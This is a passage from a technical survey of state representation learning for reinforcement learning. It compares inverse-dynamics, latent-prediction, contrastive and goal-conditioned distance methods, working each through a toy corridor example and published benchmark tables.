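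Their logs came from trained agents. With random actions, where the agent ends up depends less and less on its first action as k grows. If a random agent starts in cell 3 of the corridor and ends in cell 5, the chance that its first move was to the right is 100% for k = 2, 75% for k = 4, 58% for k = 10 and 51% for k = 20. The best possible classifier still predicts slightly better if it tells the end cells apart, so the theorem of Lamb and colleagues holds with unlimited data. With limited data, a classifier can easily miss the difference between 51% and 50%. Rudolph and colleagues therefore argue that long horizons work only on logs of purposeful behaviour.

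A large K is sometimes unavoidable. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) corrects the proof for AC-State, which wrongly assumed that K = D is always enough. Two states get different codes only if the agent can reach both from some common state in exactly the same number of steps. Levine and colleagues give a four-state example with D = 3 where reaching two of the states this way takes four steps. They prove that the number of steps needed, if finite, never exceeds 2D² + D, which is 210 for D = 10.

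No finite K is enough if the dynamics are periodic, meaning that the agent can return to a state only after multiples of some fixed number of steps greater than one. Levine and colleagues tested this on images of nine mazes, only one of which held the agent being trained. AC-State learned a code good enough for planning in all 20 training runs on the ordinary version, but in only 1 of 20 on a version with periodic dynamics. They fixed this by adding a loss for predicting the next code from the current code and the action, which succeeded in 19 of 20 runs. They call the failures edge cases, since a single state where the agent can stay put removes them. The corridor has two such states, at its end walls.

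The six-state ring has none. Every move takes the agent from an odd-numbered state to an even-numbered one or back, so the agent can't control whether the number is odd, which changes by itself at every step, like the light. The modulo-3 code drops only this information. A multi-step model doesn't need to separate opposite states on this ring, and predicting the next code doesn't separate them either, because merged states always lead to merged states. In the theory of Levine and colleagues, this smaller code is a correct answer. But if the reward is in state 1, the agent should move left from state 2 and right from state 5, and the code merges these two states.

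In *Uniqueness and Complexity of Inverse MDP Models* (2022), Hutter and Hansen found that a one-step inverse model and the policy are sometimes enough to work out the multi-step models, or even the full transition probabilities.

### Action-bisimulation

Rudolph and colleagues avoid long horizons by borrowing the recursion from bisimulation. Their method replaces the difference in reward with a difference in one-step inverse codes, and it trains on random actions. It has two encoders. The one-step encoder ψ, trained with the inverse loss and the size penalty, is finished first and then stays fixed. The encoder φ, which the agent will use, trains to match this distance:

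d(s, t) = (1 − c) ‖ψ(s) − ψ(t)‖₁ + c · average over a of W( P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a) ).

The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets how much later steps count. The average gives every action equal weight. Training repeats three steps:

1. A forward model learns to predict the next code φ(s′) from φ(s) and a, as a normal distribution.
2. For pairs of states drawn from the log, the method computes d, using the forward model's predictions in place of the true next states.
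3. The encoder φ moves so that ‖φ(s) − φ(t)‖₁ gets closer to d.

The targets in step 2 come from a slowly updated copy of φ, which keeps them from shifting too quickly.

The recursion repairs the modulo-3 code by separating cells that it merges, such as 1 and 4. Let ψ be that code, with a distance of 1 between any two different values, and let c = 0.9. Cells 1 and 4 have the same ψ, so the first term of their distance is zero. But moving left from cell 1 leaves the agent in cell 1, while moving left from cell 4 takes it to cell 3, and ψ separates cells 1 and 3. Solving for all pairs gives d(1, 4) ≈ 0.38, more than the 0.29 between neighbouring cells 1 and 2. Red and green states in the same cell stay at distance zero, because ψ merges them and every action leads to another pair that differs only in colour. Rudolph and colleagues prove that the code learned this way contains nothing about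 features that neither respond to the agent nor affect it, provided that the logged actions are uniformly random and ψ is minimal.

Action-bisimulation keeps some of the one-step encoder's errors. On the six-state ring, opposite states have the same ψ and each action leads from them to opposite states again, so the distance between them is zero. If ψ encodes only a display of the last action, the same action produces the same display from any two states, and the recursion never recovers the rest of the image. Rudolph and colleagues name this dependence on ψ as the method's main limitation.

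### The navigation experiments

The experiments use three navigation environments. Nav2D is a 15 × 15 grid with 20 randomly placed obstacles. Pointmaze is a physics simulation, seen from above, in which the agent steers a point around obstacles. Habitat uses 3D scans of real buildings. The encoders trained on 100,000 to 1 million random transitions, and then an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm ran for 2 million steps, or 7 million in Pointmaze.

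Rudolph and colleagues compared action-bisimulation with its own one-step encoder, ACRO, a baseline that learned from scratch, and two encoders that use no actions. The β-VAE learns to reconstruct the image, and CURL learns to match altered copies of the same image. The table gives the final scores (higher is better), and the learning curves are averages over five random seeds.

| Encoder | Nav2D | Pointmaze | Habitat |
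|---|---|---|---|
| Action-bisimulation | −14.3 ± 0.5 | −30.8 ± 3.7 | 0.775 ± 0.005 |
| One-step inverse | −12.6 ± 2.0 | −29.7 ± 3.9 | 0.772 ± 0.163 |
| ACRO | −49.4 ± 0.3 | −127.9 ± 0.6 | 0.737 ± 0.007 |
| β-VAE | −13.9 ± 2.3 | −128.4 ± 0.5 | 0.138 ± 0.022 |
| CURL | −44.8 ± 7.5 | −128.4 ± 0.5 | 0.766 ± 0.019 |
| From scratch | −14.5 ± 1.6 | −128.4 ± 0.1 | 0.728 ± 0.029 |

Action-bisimulation and the one-step encoder reach almost the same final performance, but Rudolph and colleagues report that action-bisimulation is substantially more sample-efficient. ACRO's score in Nav2D is close to −50, which is what an agent gets if it never reaches the goal, since each of the episode's 50 steps gives a reward of −1. This fits the argument that ACRO's predictions are underdetermined on random data.

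In a fourth test, video clips replaced the background of Pointmaze. All the other methods' learning curves fell well behind, while action-bisimulation lost little. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that the one-step encoder mostly ignores obstacles, because an obstacle affects the next move only when the agent is right beside it. In Nav2D, they added single obstacles around the agent and measured how much each encoder's code changed. The one-step code changed only for adjacent obstacles, while the action-bisimulation code also changed for more distant ones. In a walled corridor, the action-bisimulation code barely changed for obstacles the agent could never reach.

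Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from these results about new rewards. The agents kept training the encoder on the new reward because this worked better than freezing it, but continued training makes the test more lenient. The goal was also at the centre of the image in every episode. If its position varied, an action-bisimulation code would leave it out, because the agent can't move the goal.

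Later work uses the same ideas but compares them with other methods, so it doesn't settle whether anything improves on action-bisimulation. Ivashkov and colleagues return to the one-step loss and compare it with SIGReg. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* compares its method with reward-based bisimulation and AC-State. Its agent collects its own data by seeking as much influence over future states as possible, so it doesn't need logged data from a policy that ignores noise.

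### Which new rewards the code can serve

An average of distances is zero only if every distance is zero, so two states at action-bisimulation distance zero lead to equivalent states under every action. This is the transition condition of bisimulation. As with bisimulation, the code therefore works for any reward that is the same in merged states, including the cell-3 reward, for which the modulo-3 code fails. However, averaging over actions loses the bound on values that taking the maximum provides, because two states can be close in this distance even if one action out of many leads from them to very different places.

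The representation cannot express a reward that depends on the light, because it encodes red and green identically. Multi-step inverse models have the same limitation. Lamb and colleagues promise good behaviour only for rewards that do not depend on what the agent cannot control, and Islam and colleagues assume such rewards. Rakelly and colleagues prove that inverse objectives are insufficient in general. Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that their encoder may discard information a later task needs, but consider this "a feature rather than a bug".

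Whether the encoder keeps the light's colour depends on whether the light affects the agent's movements, not on whether the agent controls the light. Suppose the light also operates a gate between cells 4 and 5, open on green and shut on red. In cell 5 on red, both moves leave the agent where it is, so the action can only be guessed. On green, only a move right leaves it there, so the action can be inferred. The one-step encoder now has to distinguish the colours in cell 5, and the recursion carries the difference back to every other cell, because the agent can reach the gate from all of them. The resulting code would support the light reward, although that reward has not changed.

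## Predicting the next state from the current state and action

A forward model predicts the next state from the current state and action, whereas an inverse dynamics model predicts the action. In latent prediction, the forward model predicts an encoding of the next state instead of the full next image, so it doesn't have to reconstruct irrelevant detail.

### The loss and its trivial solution

An encoder φ turns states into codes, and a predictor g takes a code and an action and outputs the next code. For each logged transition (s, a, s′), training adjusts both to reduce

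‖ g(φ(s), a) − φ(s′) ‖².

Many versions predict several steps ahead. They encode the first state of a logged sequence, apply g with the first action, feed the output back into g with the second action, and so on. At each step they compare the predicted code with the code of the state the agent actually reached.

The loss needs actions because cell 3 of the corridor leads to cell 2 or cell 4 depending on the move. It doesn't need rewards or a policy, since P(s′ | s, a) is the same whichever policy chose the action. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) trains its model without rewards or a policy. The policy that collected the log only affects how often each state and action appears in the training data.

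Every transition in the corridor is certain. A code can therefore reach zero loss if each action takes any two states that share a code to states that also share a code. This is the transition condition of bisimulation without the reward condition. The modulo-3 code fails, because moving left from cells 1 and 4 leads to cells with different codes. These codes all pass:

- the full state
- the cell alone
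- the colour alone, because each colour always follows the other
- the same code for every state.

The last is the trivial solution, known as collapse. It predicts perfectly but is useless, and the loss does not favour the full state over it. Ni and colleagues attribute collapse to the lack of rewards, since Q-learning also trains on its own estimates but the observed rewards keep those estimates from all becoming equal.

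### Preventing collapse

A common remedy is to treat φ(s′) as a fixed target, so that each update moves the prediction towards the target and not the reverse. Ni and colleagues prove that this "stop-gradient" prevents collapse in linear models. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had shown the same for an encoder whose predictor is always optimal for the current codes.

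The argument is short. Write the encoder as a matrix Φ with one row per state and one column per feature, and the linear predictor as a matrix P. Let e be the prediction error. If P is the least-squares best, e is uncorrelated with every feature, so E[φ(s) eᵀ] = 0. Up to a constant factor, the update to the encoder satisfies

Φᵀ (dΦ/dt) = −E[φ(s) eᵀ] Pᵀ = 0.

The matrix ΦᵀΦ, which holds the lengths of the features and the angles between them, therefore never changes, so features that start perpendicular stay perpendicular. In the paper's simulations, the features began to align when the target could also change or when noise corrupted the predictor.

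Neural networks do not meet these conditions exactly, so many recent systems add another term to the loss. *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026) distinguishes methods that make the code carry information about the action from methods that control how the codes are distributed, such as SIGReg. *Action-Consequence Alignment* combines the two. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) argues that controlling a code's overall statistics, such as variance, does not ensure that it captures how actions change the state. For example, the colour-only code, with colours coded as +1 and −1, has plenty of variance and is perfectly predictable, but it holds no information about where the agent is.

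### Each action's outcome or the average outcome

If the predictor doesn't receive the action, it learns the average outcome under the policy that collected the data. Whether the predictor receives the action affects which features the representation keeps when it is too small to hold them all. *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues, 2024) analyses this effect for linear models.

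In a world with two rooms and the flipping light, one action stays in the room and another crosses to the other. Four features describe this world completely: a constant, the room (+1 or −1), the colour (+1 or −1), and the product of room and colour. Each action multiplies each feature by a fixed number. Crossing, for example, multiplies the room feature by −1. Prediction under the average action ranks features by the square of their average multiplier, while prediction under each action ranks them by the average of their squared multipliers. For each feature, the difference between the two scores is the variance of its multiplier across actions.

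| Feature | Stay | Cross | Average action | Each action | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Room | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Colour | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Room × colour | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A two-feature code trained on the average action keeps the constant and the colour. It drops the room because the agent is equally likely to be in either room after a random action. Prediction under each action ranks all four features equally, so it no longer favours discarding the room, but it doesn't favour discarding the light either. Khetarpal and colleagues also turned the variance into a training objective, which keeps only the features that distinguish actions.

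They then showed that, on average over randomly drawn rewards, prediction under the average action fits a one-step version of V, prediction under each action fits a one-step version of Q, and the variance objective fits a one-step version of the advantage, which is Q minus V. The proof assumes that all states are equally common in the data, that actions are uniformly random, and that the actions' transition matrices are symmetric and share the same eigenvectors. The two rooms meet these assumptions, but the corridor breaks the symmetry assumption because moving right leads from cell 2 to cell 3 but not from cell 3 to cell 2.

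Khetarpal and colleagues checked the match on 100 random Markov decision processes, each with ten states and four actions, using four-dimensional representations. The table gives the squared error in fitting each full value function.

| Quantity | Average action | Each action | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 6.32 | 6.48 | 10,005.53 |
| Q | 8.31 | 8.01 | 10,005.97 |
| Advantage | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.43 |

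The first two objectives are nearly tied on V and Q, and the advantage is the only measure on which all three clearly differ. The variance objective's very large errors probably come from dropping the constant feature, since most of a state's value is common to all states.

Larger tests combined the prediction loss with ordinary training on the task's own reward. Predicting under each action gave the best results in three of four Minigrid tasks and two of three classic control tasks, and tied with the average-action version in the others. These results support including the action, but the tests didn't measure transfer to a new reward.

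### Action-equivariant embeddings

A code is action-equivariant if encoding a state and then applying the action in code space gives the same result as acting first and then encoding. Van der Pol, Kipf and colleagues (2020) learned such codes in *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* by predicting the next code as the current code plus a learned shift that depends on the action. Their loss also has a term for predicting the reward and a contrastive term, which prevents collapse by pushing the predicted next code at least a set distance away from the codes of other states drawn at random from the same trajectory.

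They prove that if transitions are deterministic, the data include every state–action pair and the loss goes to zero, the learned model is a homomorphism of the original process. Its transitions and rewards then match the original's, so a policy optimal in the model is optimal in the original. If transitions are random, the predictor outputs an average of the possible next states' codes. An action that leads to cell 2 or cell 4 with equal probability could then appear to lead to cell 3.

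When the goal changes, the planner only has to move the reward to the new goal's code. This works if no other state shares that code, which the contrastive term ensures for states in the same trajectory. In the corridor, this term would give all ten states different codes. These codes would work for every reward, including the light reward, but would not merge any states.

In one experiment, the agent saw images of a room, picked up a key and delivered it to a corner. Training used 1,000 trajectories of random actions, and episodes lasted at most 100 steps. The table gives the average number of steps to finish on the training goals and on new goals.

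| Method | Training goals | New goals |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant code, one contrasting state | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| Equivariant code, no contrasting states | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Code that reconstructs the image | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| Policy trained directly on goals, no model | 10.0 | 67.3 |

Without the reward term, an agent using the equivariant code still took 7.4 steps on new goals when the contrastive term used three contrasting states, but 68.5 when it used one. A sufficiently strong contrastive term can therefore replace the reward term. However, every new task was to reach a goal state, and none had a dense reward.

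### Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction

Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, asked whether latent prediction alone could provide features for zero-shot reinforcement learning. Their method, RLDP, takes a logged sequence of H steps, starts from h₀ = φ(s₀), and repeatedly applies h_{t+1} = g(h_t, a_t). The loss is

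‖h₁ − φ̄(s₁)‖² + … + ‖h_H − φ̄(s_H)‖²,

where φ̄ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder that serves as a fixed target. After this training, RLDP freezes the encoder and uses successor features to learn a policy for each weighted sum of the features.

The fixed targets did prevent complete collapse. But Jajoo and colleagues found that the codes of different states still became more similar as training went on. This matters because the method can only promise good policies for rewards in the span of the features, and the span shrinks as the features become alike. They therefore scale every code to length √d, where d is the number of features, and add the penalty

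‖ E[φ(s) φ(s)ᵀ] − I ‖²,

multiplied by a constant λ. The penalty is zero when each feature's square averages 1 over the data and the product of any two different features averages 0. A constant code scores d² − d, or 261,632 for d = 512. Even λ = 0.01 stopped the codes from becoming more similar, and λ = 1 gave the best returns.

The number of features affects what the code keeps. The corridor's cell-only code satisfies both terms with five features but not with ten, because functions of the cell provide at most five independent features. With ten, only a code that separates all ten states has zero penalty, and every possible reward is in its span. The prediction loss doesn't depend on whether the code includes the light, so the encoder keeps it because of the penalty.

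### The control bound

Jajoo and colleagues prove a guarantee for the one-step version. Let L be the total loss, with the penalty included, and J the expected discounted return. If L < λ, the learned policy π̂ satisfies

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ [ D R_max / (1 − γ)² ] √( L / (1 − √(L/λ)) ) + ε / (1 − γ).

R_max is the largest possible reward, and ε measures how far the policy is from always choosing the action with the highest learned value. D measures how differently the best policy and the learned policy distribute their visits over states and actions, relative to the data. It is finite only if the data include every state–action pair that either policy visits.

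The proof has three steps. First, a small penalty keeps the features nearly independent, so a reward of limited size has limited weights, whereas two nearly identical features might need huge weights of opposite sign. Second, because the weights are limited, an error in the predicted code causes only a limited error in the predicted value. Third, these one-step errors add up over the future, which contributes the factors of 1/(1 − γ).

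The bound makes the strong assumptions that the reward and the learned action values are linear in the features, and that the action values are consistent with the learned model wherever there are data. In the system itself, a neural network computes the successor features from the state, so the action values may not satisfy the linearity assumption. The bound can also be loose. With γ = 0.9, λ = 1, L = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, it equals 10.5 × D, but no policy can lose more than 10. For rewards beyond the horizon H, a multi-step version adds 2γᴴ/(1 − γ), which is 11.8 when H = 5.

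### Offline and humanoid results

In the main offline test, Jajoo and colleagues trained without rewards on logs from an exploration algorithm in four simulated environments, then tested on four new tasks in each. They used four seeds, 512 features and H = 5. They compared RLDP with forward-backward representations (FB), which learn features together with predictions of which states a set of improving policies will visit, and proto successor measures (PSM), which do this for a fixed collection of policies. The table shows the published scores averaged over the four tasks in each environment.

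| Environment | Untrained encoder | FB | PSM | RLDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 198 | 764 | 712 | 624 |
| Cheetah | 128 | 377 | 434 | 436 |
| Quadruped | 171 | 554 | 546 | 613 |
| Pointmass | 183 | 610 | 629 | 671 |

RLDP scored higher than FB on nine of the sixteen tasks and higher than PSM on nine. Its largest win over both was on Quadruped Jump, where it scored 733, FB 567 and PSM 550. Its largest loss was on Walker Flip, where it scored 493, PSM 621 and FB 977. FB's score on Walker Flip fell to 206 when each method used its own preferred number of features, so FB's win there depended heavily on that setting.

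The humanoid test has 69 action dimensions and 45 tasks, such as crawling, sitting down and raising the arms. Jajoo and colleagues trained each encoder on 5 million logged transitions, froze it, and then trained policies through 20 million steps of new interaction while keeping them close to recorded human motion. RLDP had the highest average on 21 tasks, FB and HILP on 10 each, and PSM on 4. HILP embeds states by how long it takes to get from one to another. On some of the tasks RLDP won, no method came close to a reference agent that learned its features online, so those wins mean little. RLDP scored 14 on one rotation task, for example, while the reference agent scored 218. RLDP also failed on some tasks that other methods could do, scoring 5 on crouching against 93 for PSM.

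### Data that cover few actions

FB trains its features on targets that include the predicted future after the action its current policy would choose. If the log never contains that action, the prediction is a guess, and its error goes into the features. For example, if a log of the corridor contains only left moves, a policy for reaching cell 5 would still move right, and FB would train on a guess about where that leads. RLDP trains its encoder only on logged actions, so these guesses can't distort its features, but the encoder also learns nothing about moving right. RLDP's later policy training does use actions that the policy chooses, so on narrow data Jajoo and colleagues add a penalty for departing from the logged actions.

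They tested this on six D4RL datasets collected from partly trained agents. Three of the datasets also include expert demonstrations. The table shows normalised returns averaged over ten seeds.

| Dataset | FB | PSM | HILP | RLDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 39.3 | 42.6 | 43.9 | 49.1 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 52.2 | 49.9 | 68.5 | 86.0 |
| Hopper, medium | 43.8 | 33.5 | 52.2 | 44.9 |
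| Hopper, medium-expert | 54.6 | 14.6 | 68.2 | 77.2 |
| Walker, medium | 43.7 | 55.7 | 56.3 | 83.8 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 60.2 | 79.3 | 93.7 | 103.9 |

RLDP leads on five of the six, and its advantage over HILP is statistically significant on three. Jajoo and colleagues report that RLDP significantly outperforms FB on all six, but on the hopper medium data the gap is about 1 point and RLDP's standard deviation is 13.

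A separate experiment on the medium-expert data tested the losses alone and in combination. On the half-cheetah, prediction alone scored 49.0 and the penalty alone 51.4, but together they scored 88.6. On the walker, each alone scored above 95. Adding FB's loss to the other two cut the walker's score from 101.3 to 27.1 but made almost no difference on the half-cheetah.

The D4RL results show that the features are stable, but they are weaker evidence about unseen rewards, because each dataset has a single test reward, the one its agents had trained on. *TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods using the same architecture and a comparable amount of tuning. On OGBench, which has sparse coverage and several goals per dataset, RLDP reached 27% of goals, against 39% for FB and 38% for HILP. On the four environments of the offline test, it scored 610 against FB's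 648. With camera images as input, however, RLDP beat FB on those environments by 526 to 456 and nearly matched it on OGBench. *Sparse-TD-JEPA* reports the same RLDP scores for the tests without images, so it is not an independent check.

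## Goal-conditioned value functions: embedding states by the time needed to reach them

An agent with a forward model must chain many predictions to work out how far away a distant state is. A goal-conditioned value function does this in one computation. It takes a state s and a goal g and returns how well a policy, usually the best one, reaches g from s. An encoder trained to support this computation arranges states by the time needed to travel between them, which makes it state-focused.

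### Reward only at the goal

Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, use a simple definition. The agent receives a reward of 1 when it is in g, and the episode then ends. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by γ. If nothing is left to chance, the best policy takes a shortest route, so

V\*(s, g) = γᵈ,

where d is the number of steps on that route. Leaving out the light, cell 1 of the corridor is four steps from cell 5, so the value is 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. An agent that tosses a coin for each move averages only 0.25 from the same start.

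The logarithm of V\* to base γ gives the number of steps to the goal, and Park and colleagues call it the temporal distance. When outcomes are random, it differs slightly from the average number of steps. If a door opens on half of all attempts, the agent needs two attempts on average, but with γ = 0.9, V\* is 0.82 and the temporal distance is 1.9. Many systems instead give the agent a reward of −1 per step until it arrives, so without discounting the value is minus the number of steps.

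A goal can also include the light's colour. Cell 3 on green and cell 3 on red are five steps apart, because the agent has to bump into a wall to change its timing. It moves right twice, bumps into the wall on its third move right, then moves left twice. An encoder trained on such goals needs to keep the colour, although the agent can't control it. Inverse dynamics training doesn't require this.

### Relabelling

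This reward can be computed from logged trajectories alone, because any later state on a trajectory can serve as the goal for an earlier one. Suppose an agent that moves by coin toss passes through cells 3, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Its log contains a four-step trip to cell 5 and nine shorter trips, even though it had no goal. Treating later states as goals is called relabelling. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chooses the number of steps between state and goal at random, and each extra step multiplies the probability by γ.

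A learner can also use relabelled data to find routes that no single trajectory followed. Suppose one trajectory goes from cell 1 to cell 3 and another from cell 3 to cell 5. Q-learning-style updates move V(s, g) towards γV(s′, g). Updates along the second trajectory give V(3, 5) = 0.81, and updates along the first then give V(1, 5) = 0.66. The learner also has to favour the better of several continuations. Both Park papers in this section do this with an expectile loss, which penalises estimates that are too low more than those that are too high.

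### Contrastive reinforcement learning

*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that an agent can learn goal values by classification. One encoder, φ, turns a state and an action into a vector, and another, ψ, turns a possible future state into a vector of the same length. The classifier's score is the inner product of the two vectors, f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a)ᵀψ(g).

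For each logged pair (s, a), training draws a true future state g⁺ from later in the trajectory and a random state g⁻ from the whole log. The two encoders learn to tell them apart by maximising

log σ( f(s, a, g⁺) ) + log( 1 − σ( f(s, a, g⁻) ) ),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a score into a probability.

To see why the score is a value function, let p(g | s, a) be the chance that a true future draw gives g, and p(g) the chance that a random draw does. The two kinds of draw are equally common, so the best estimate of the probability that g is a true future is p(g | s, a) / ( p(g | s, a) + p(g) ). Setting this equal to σ(f) gives the optimal score f\*:

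exp f\*(s, a, g) = p(g | s, a) / p(g).

The numerator is the action value for a reward of 1 − γ on every visit to g, under the policy that collected the data. The denominator doesn't depend on the action, so the action with the highest score also has the highest value.

In the corridor, a coin-tossing agent spends a fifth of its time in each cell, so p(cell 5) = 0.2. From cell 4, p(cell 5 | s, a) is 0.38 after a move right and 0.16 after a move left. The score is 0.65 for moving right and −0.21 for moving left, so the better action correctly ranks higher. But 0.38 is the value of moving right and then tossing coins again. The best policy would move right and stay in cell 5, for a value of 1.

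Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, training on a fixed log performs one approximate step of policy improvement. Further steps need fresh data. The method can also miss routes that combine parts of different trajectories. In the example with two trajectories, cell 5 never comes after cell 1 in the same trajectory, so the classifier learns to treat it as unreachable from cell 1.

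Even so, the method beat all the baselines on five of six offline datasets in which a four-legged robot crosses a maze. On one of the largest mazes it scored 54, against 47.5 for IQL, which uses Q-learning-style updates but did not relabel goals in that comparison.

### Travel time as straight-line distance

Park, Kreiman and Levine (2024), in *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations*, use one encoder and train it so that the straight-line distance between two codes is the travel time:

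d\*(s, g) = ‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖.

The function φ maps each state to a code in a Hilbert space (a space with an inner product, such as Euclidean space). The method defines the value of state s for goal g as V(s, g) = −‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖ and fits it to relabelled triples (s, s′, g), without using actions. In the corridor, using each cell's number as its code gives an exact fit, because the distance between two codes is then the number of steps between the cells.

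A policy then learns from logged actions to maximise the inner product of φ(s′) − φ(s) with z, for every direction z in the code space. This rewards movement in the direction z. To reach a goal, the agent chooses the direction from φ(s) to φ(g). Park and colleagues prove that this is optimal if 4ε + δ < 1, where ε is the largest error in any distance and δ is the largest error in the direction of movement. This guarantee requires every distance to be accurate to within a quarter of a step.

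In some worlds, the distances between codes can't all match the number of steps between states. With the light included, the corridor's ten states form a ring, because each state has two neighbours and the agent can circle through all ten. Cell 1 on green and cell 5 on red are opposite each other, five steps apart either way round. If all distances were exact, both routes would lie on the same straight line, so the first stops on the two routes would share a code although they are two steps apart. Any choice of codes has an error of at least 0.58 steps somewhere, because the squared diagonals of a quadrilateral never add up to more than its squared sides. Exact distances are sufficient for the agent to take the shortest route, but they aren't necessary. With ten codes spaced evenly around a circle, the agent would still go the shorter way round.

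A straight-line distance is also symmetric, so it can't represent a trip that takes longer in one direction than the other. Ignoring the light again, suppose that moving right in cell 5 drops the agent down a slide into cell 1. The trip from cell 5 to cell 1 then takes one step, and the return takes four. If a symmetric embedding learns the average, 2.5, an agent going from cell 4 to cell 1 will estimate that cell 5 is 2.5 steps from the goal and cell 3 is 2, so it will go left and take three steps instead of two.

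Park and colleagues acknowledge both problems and treat the embedding as an approximation. On the large "diverse" robot maze, their agent reached the goal 46% of the time, against 56% for a version of IQL trained to reach goals. Their agent's success rate rose to 64.5% when it aimed for a logged state about halfway to the goal, and repeated this process to find nearer targets. Errors in the embedding are less likely to send the agent the wrong way when the target is closer.

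### Quasimetrics

A quasimetric is a distance that can differ by direction. It only has to be zero from a state to itself and satisfy the triangle inequality, d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g). Shortest travel times satisfy this inequality because going through w is one way of getting to g. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) proves that, conversely, every quasimetric is minus the optimal value function of some goal-reaching problem. The negated values of a suboptimal policy may not form a quasimetric.

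Their method, QRL, uses a network that can only output quasimetrics. Training pushes states as far apart as possible, while requiring d(s, s′) ≤ 1 for every logged transition. In the corridor, cells 1 and 5 are four steps apart, so this constraint limits their distance to at most 4, and the push raises it to exactly 4. Wang and colleagues compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, where the shortest chain sets the distance. They prove that the method recovers the optimal values if transitions are deterministic and the data cover enough states and goals.

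The experiment uses a car that must build up momentum to climb a hill, where gravity makes travel much easier in one direction than the other. All methods trained on a log of random actions. The table gives normalised returns, averaged over five seeds, for reaching the hilltop and for reaching nine goals. Every row comes from training on many goals.

| Method | Hilltop | Nine goals |
|---|---|---|
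| QRL | 95.9 | 85.6 |
| QRL's objective with a symmetric distance | 96.1 | 73.3 |
| Q-learning | 89.3 | 22.1 |
| Q-learning with a quasimetric | 96.3 | 85.5 |
| Contrastive | 83.9 | 53.8 |
| Contrastive with a quasimetric | 83.9 | 72.3 |

Making the distance symmetric doesn't lower the score when the goal is the hilltop, but it lowers the score by 12 points on the nine goals. Q-learning with a quasimetric does as well as QRL, so most of the gain here comes from the quasimetric rather than QRL's objective. But on simulated robot arms with continuous actions, a similar combination did much worse than QRL.

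Later methods combine the contrastive and quasimetric approaches. *Learning Temporal Distances* (2024) constructs a quasimetric from contrastive estimates of future visits. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) adds constraints so that the distances become optimal even when the logged behaviour is poor or the environment is random. It reports gains on tasks that require combining trajectories, where contrastive methods struggled, and in noisy environments, where quasimetric networks struggled. *Hitting Time Isomorphism for Multi-Stage Planning with Foundation Policies* (2026) keeps the Hilbert space but drops the straight-line distance. It proves that the expected travel time between two states is a linear function of the displacement between their embeddings if the features are rich enough to make the dynamics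 linear.

### Describing a goal by its distances

*Dual Goal Representations* describes a goal by its temporal distance from every state. In the corridor without the light, cell 5 becomes (4, 3, 2, 1, 0) and cell 3 becomes (2, 1, 0, 1, 2). This list is enough to choose the best action, because it contains the value of every state the action could lead to. The paper also proves that two observations of the same underlying state get the same list, so noise in the goal image doesn't change it. What counts as noise depends on how the goal is defined. For the list to be unaffected by the light, reaching cell 5 must count as success on either colour.

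A long list is impractical, so the method learns V(s, g) = ψ(s)ᵀφ(g) and gives φ(g) to the policy as its description of the goal. Because ψ and φ are separate encoders, the value function can represent trips that are possible in only one direction. On 13 tasks, this version averaged 42% success, compared with 38% for a symmetric distance. In the main comparison on the same tasks, the agent averaged 41% with φ(g) and 34% with the raw goal. The gains were large on some object-moving tasks, such as 60% against 35% with two cubes, but success was lower with φ(g) when a robot had to dribble a ball, at 31% against 47%. The agent with φ(g) also failed completely on two camera-based puzzles, where an agent with the raw goal image reached 22% and 65%. Park and colleagues suggest that the network needs to process the goal and current images together.

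More accurate distances may not improve performance further. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) replaced the learned code with exact distances computed in simulated mazes. The exact code did better in two of nine comparisons, the learned code did better in one, and the other six showed no clear difference. In the large robot maze, they then corrupted the exact code until it ranked distant goals in reverse order, and the success rate fell by only about 5 or 6 points.

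Changing how the agent encodes its own position mattered much more. Adding fixed random sine and cosine functions of its coordinates raised success in that maze from 32% to 84% with one algorithm. These features contain no information about travel time or the maze's layout, but they make nearby positions easier for the network to tell apart. Sakib and colleagues limit their conclusion to navigation from coordinates, so it doesn't contradict the gains on object-moving tasks.

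### Values and actions need different information

A code for a goal can predict values exactly without containing enough information to choose actions. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent on a line of cells, where the code for a goal is its distance from the agent. From cell 3, cells 1 and 5 both get code 2. The code gives the exact value of either goal, but the agent can't tell from it whether to go left or right.

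A goal code is action-sufficient if, once we know the state and the code, also knowing the goal doesn't help us predict the best action. This property was computed exactly for many codes in a small grid world with two movable cubes. Success depended much more on action sufficiency than on how well the code preserved values. For example, a code that kept only the direction to the goal did well, although it discarded distance.

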